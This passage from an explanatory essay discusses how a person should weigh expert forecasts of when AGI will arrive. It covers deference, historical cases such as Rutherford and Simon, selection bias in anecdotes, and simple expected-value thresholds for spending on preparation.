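Forecasters who expect early dates reply that deferring hardly changes their forecasts, because they have already studied the doubters' arguments. Someone who gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years might defer to other experts and move to a slightly later median and a wider range. That can also mean more probability on very early dates, since some experts expect full automation almost immediately.

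This reply fits Bayes' rule, under which an opinion adds little once you have counted the reasons for it. But the reply is convincing only from someone who understands the doubts well enough to explain what would make them correct. Nadia has read articles about AI but has never trained a model or questioned a skeptical researcher at length, so she should defer more than a forecaster who has done both.

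Deferring doesn't spare Nadia from judging, because she has to decide whom to defer to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups by the year in which each gave AGI a 25% chance of having arrived:

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by |
|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, 2023 | About 2029 |
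| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 |

The dates differ by 21 years, partly because the groups used different definitions and answered at different times. Nadia can use Goldman's criteria to choose between them, but she has to evaluate each group's arguments, interests and record to do so. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to all five groups and concludes that expert opinion doesn't settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

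80,000 Hours also argues that if 30% of experts said your aircraft was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you should act as if there were a serious risk of an explosion, rather than do nothing because there was no consensus. This is clearly right about boarding the aircraft, but it doesn't show that the chance of an explosion is 30%. A passenger who trusted the majority enough to put the chance at 1% would also refuse to fly. Refusing does little more than delay the passenger, while preparing for AGI can mean giving up a great deal, so Nadia can't use the comparison to decide how much to prepare.

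The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, combines his own judgement with deference. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves the remaining 25% for later dates, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly because some smart people, such as the proponents of "AI as Normal Technology", think such dates possible. He mostly adopts the AI Futures Project's dates and prefers the later ones within the project, partly because he is cautious about relying on his own reasoning.

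Suppose Nadia's own reasoning gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, 60% by 2034 and 90% by 2045. She puts 20% weight on the view of experts who give it only 5% by 2034 and 20% by 2045. Her combined forecast is then 49% by 2034 and 76% by 2045. Including the experts' view makes her median only about two years later, but it raises the chance of AGI arriving after 2045, or never, from 10% to 24%.

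### Rutherford's moonshine and Simon's twenty years

People on both sides also appeal to history. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942. In a 2008 essay on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky used Rutherford's remark as a warning against experts who confidently dismiss a technology.

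Deferring to researchers can also make a forecast too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Someone who deferred to him would have expected something close to AGI by 1985.

Neither case supports simply trusting an outsider over the experts. Szilard was a physicist, so the Rutherford story shows one expert foreseeing what another did not. Rutherford was also largely right about the method he was discussing, because firing protons at atoms used far more energy than it released. Power stations instead use fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. Researchers who doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI could likewise be right about those approaches, and someone could still find another route within ten years. Simon's prediction shows that a leading researcher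 can badly underestimate how much work is left.

Collecting more stories like these wouldn't tell Nadia how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts had dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies as distant, and 50 of them had arrived soon afterwards. A writer could fill a chapter with ten of the 50, and readers might conclude that experts' dismissals are worthless, although 95% were right. The writer could have told the same ten stories if 500 had arrived soon, so the chapter would be almost no evidence about whether experts are wrong 5% or 50% of the time. To find the rate, someone would have to list the predictions before knowing how they turned out, or at least collect them by a rule that ignores the outcome.

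*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2015 analysis of 95 AI predictions, which found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. This weakens the case for deferring to experts, but it doesn't suggest that outsiders predict any better. The analysis also can't show whether early or late predictions are more reliable, because by 2015 a prediction of AGI by 1985 had had time to fail and a prediction for 2060 had not.

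### Acting on a probability below one half

Nadia's belief about when AGI will arrive doesn't settle what she should do. Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and said he meant about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Rabi's point would hold even if Fermi's estimate was reasonable.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, applies this reasoning to AI. Governments plan for a crisis over Taiwan, even if they think one unlikely, because it would be so serious. The report recommends preparing for early AGI in the same way, for example by improving the ability to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

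Suppose a government can build a testing team now for $200 million. If AGI arrives by 2032, the team will prevent $2.5 billion of damage. If AGI arrives later, the government would have had time to build the team anyway, so the early spending is wasted. Where *p* is the chance of arrival by 2032, *C* is the cost and *L* is the loss prevented, the team is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*.

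Here the threshold is 8%. A skeptical researcher who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2032 expects the team to save $375 million, and Nadia, who gives it 45%, expects $1.1 billion. Both should support the team, even though the researcher thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then, so they don't need to settle who should defer to whom.

That changes if preparation is more expensive. Suppose strict licensing of AI systems would cost $3 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2032. The threshold is now a 30% chance of AGI by 2032, so Nadia should support licensing and the researcher should oppose it. Whether Nadia supports licensing could therefore depend on how far she defers to the researcher.

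The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. The RAND report notes that badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source development and make it harder to use AI for defence. Such rules can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. If including these harms doubled the cost of licensing to $6 billion, the threshold would be 60% and even Nadia should oppose it.

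Large enough losses can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. If a planner estimates the damage at $10 trillion, a 0.01% chance of preventing it justifies spending $1 billion, but nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.01% chance from one a hundred times smaller. The calculation is more trustworthy when the probability is around 10% and the planner can explain how the spending would help.

If the testing team takes three years to build and AGI arrives in two, the money saves nothing. Funding the team now helps only if AGI arrives after the team is ready but before the government would have built one anyway, so the decision should depend on the probability of that. The RAND report accepts that many of the preparations it recommends wouldn't be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right, so it favours starting at once with those that governments can complete quickly.

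Some measures can wait for clearer signs. For example, governments can delay extra support for displaced workers until they see jobs disappearing, but they need to build the system that pays for it years earlier. The chance of early AGI is also a weak reason to abandon slow projects, because a research project with a one-in-five chance of finishing too late to matter keeps four fifths of its expected value.
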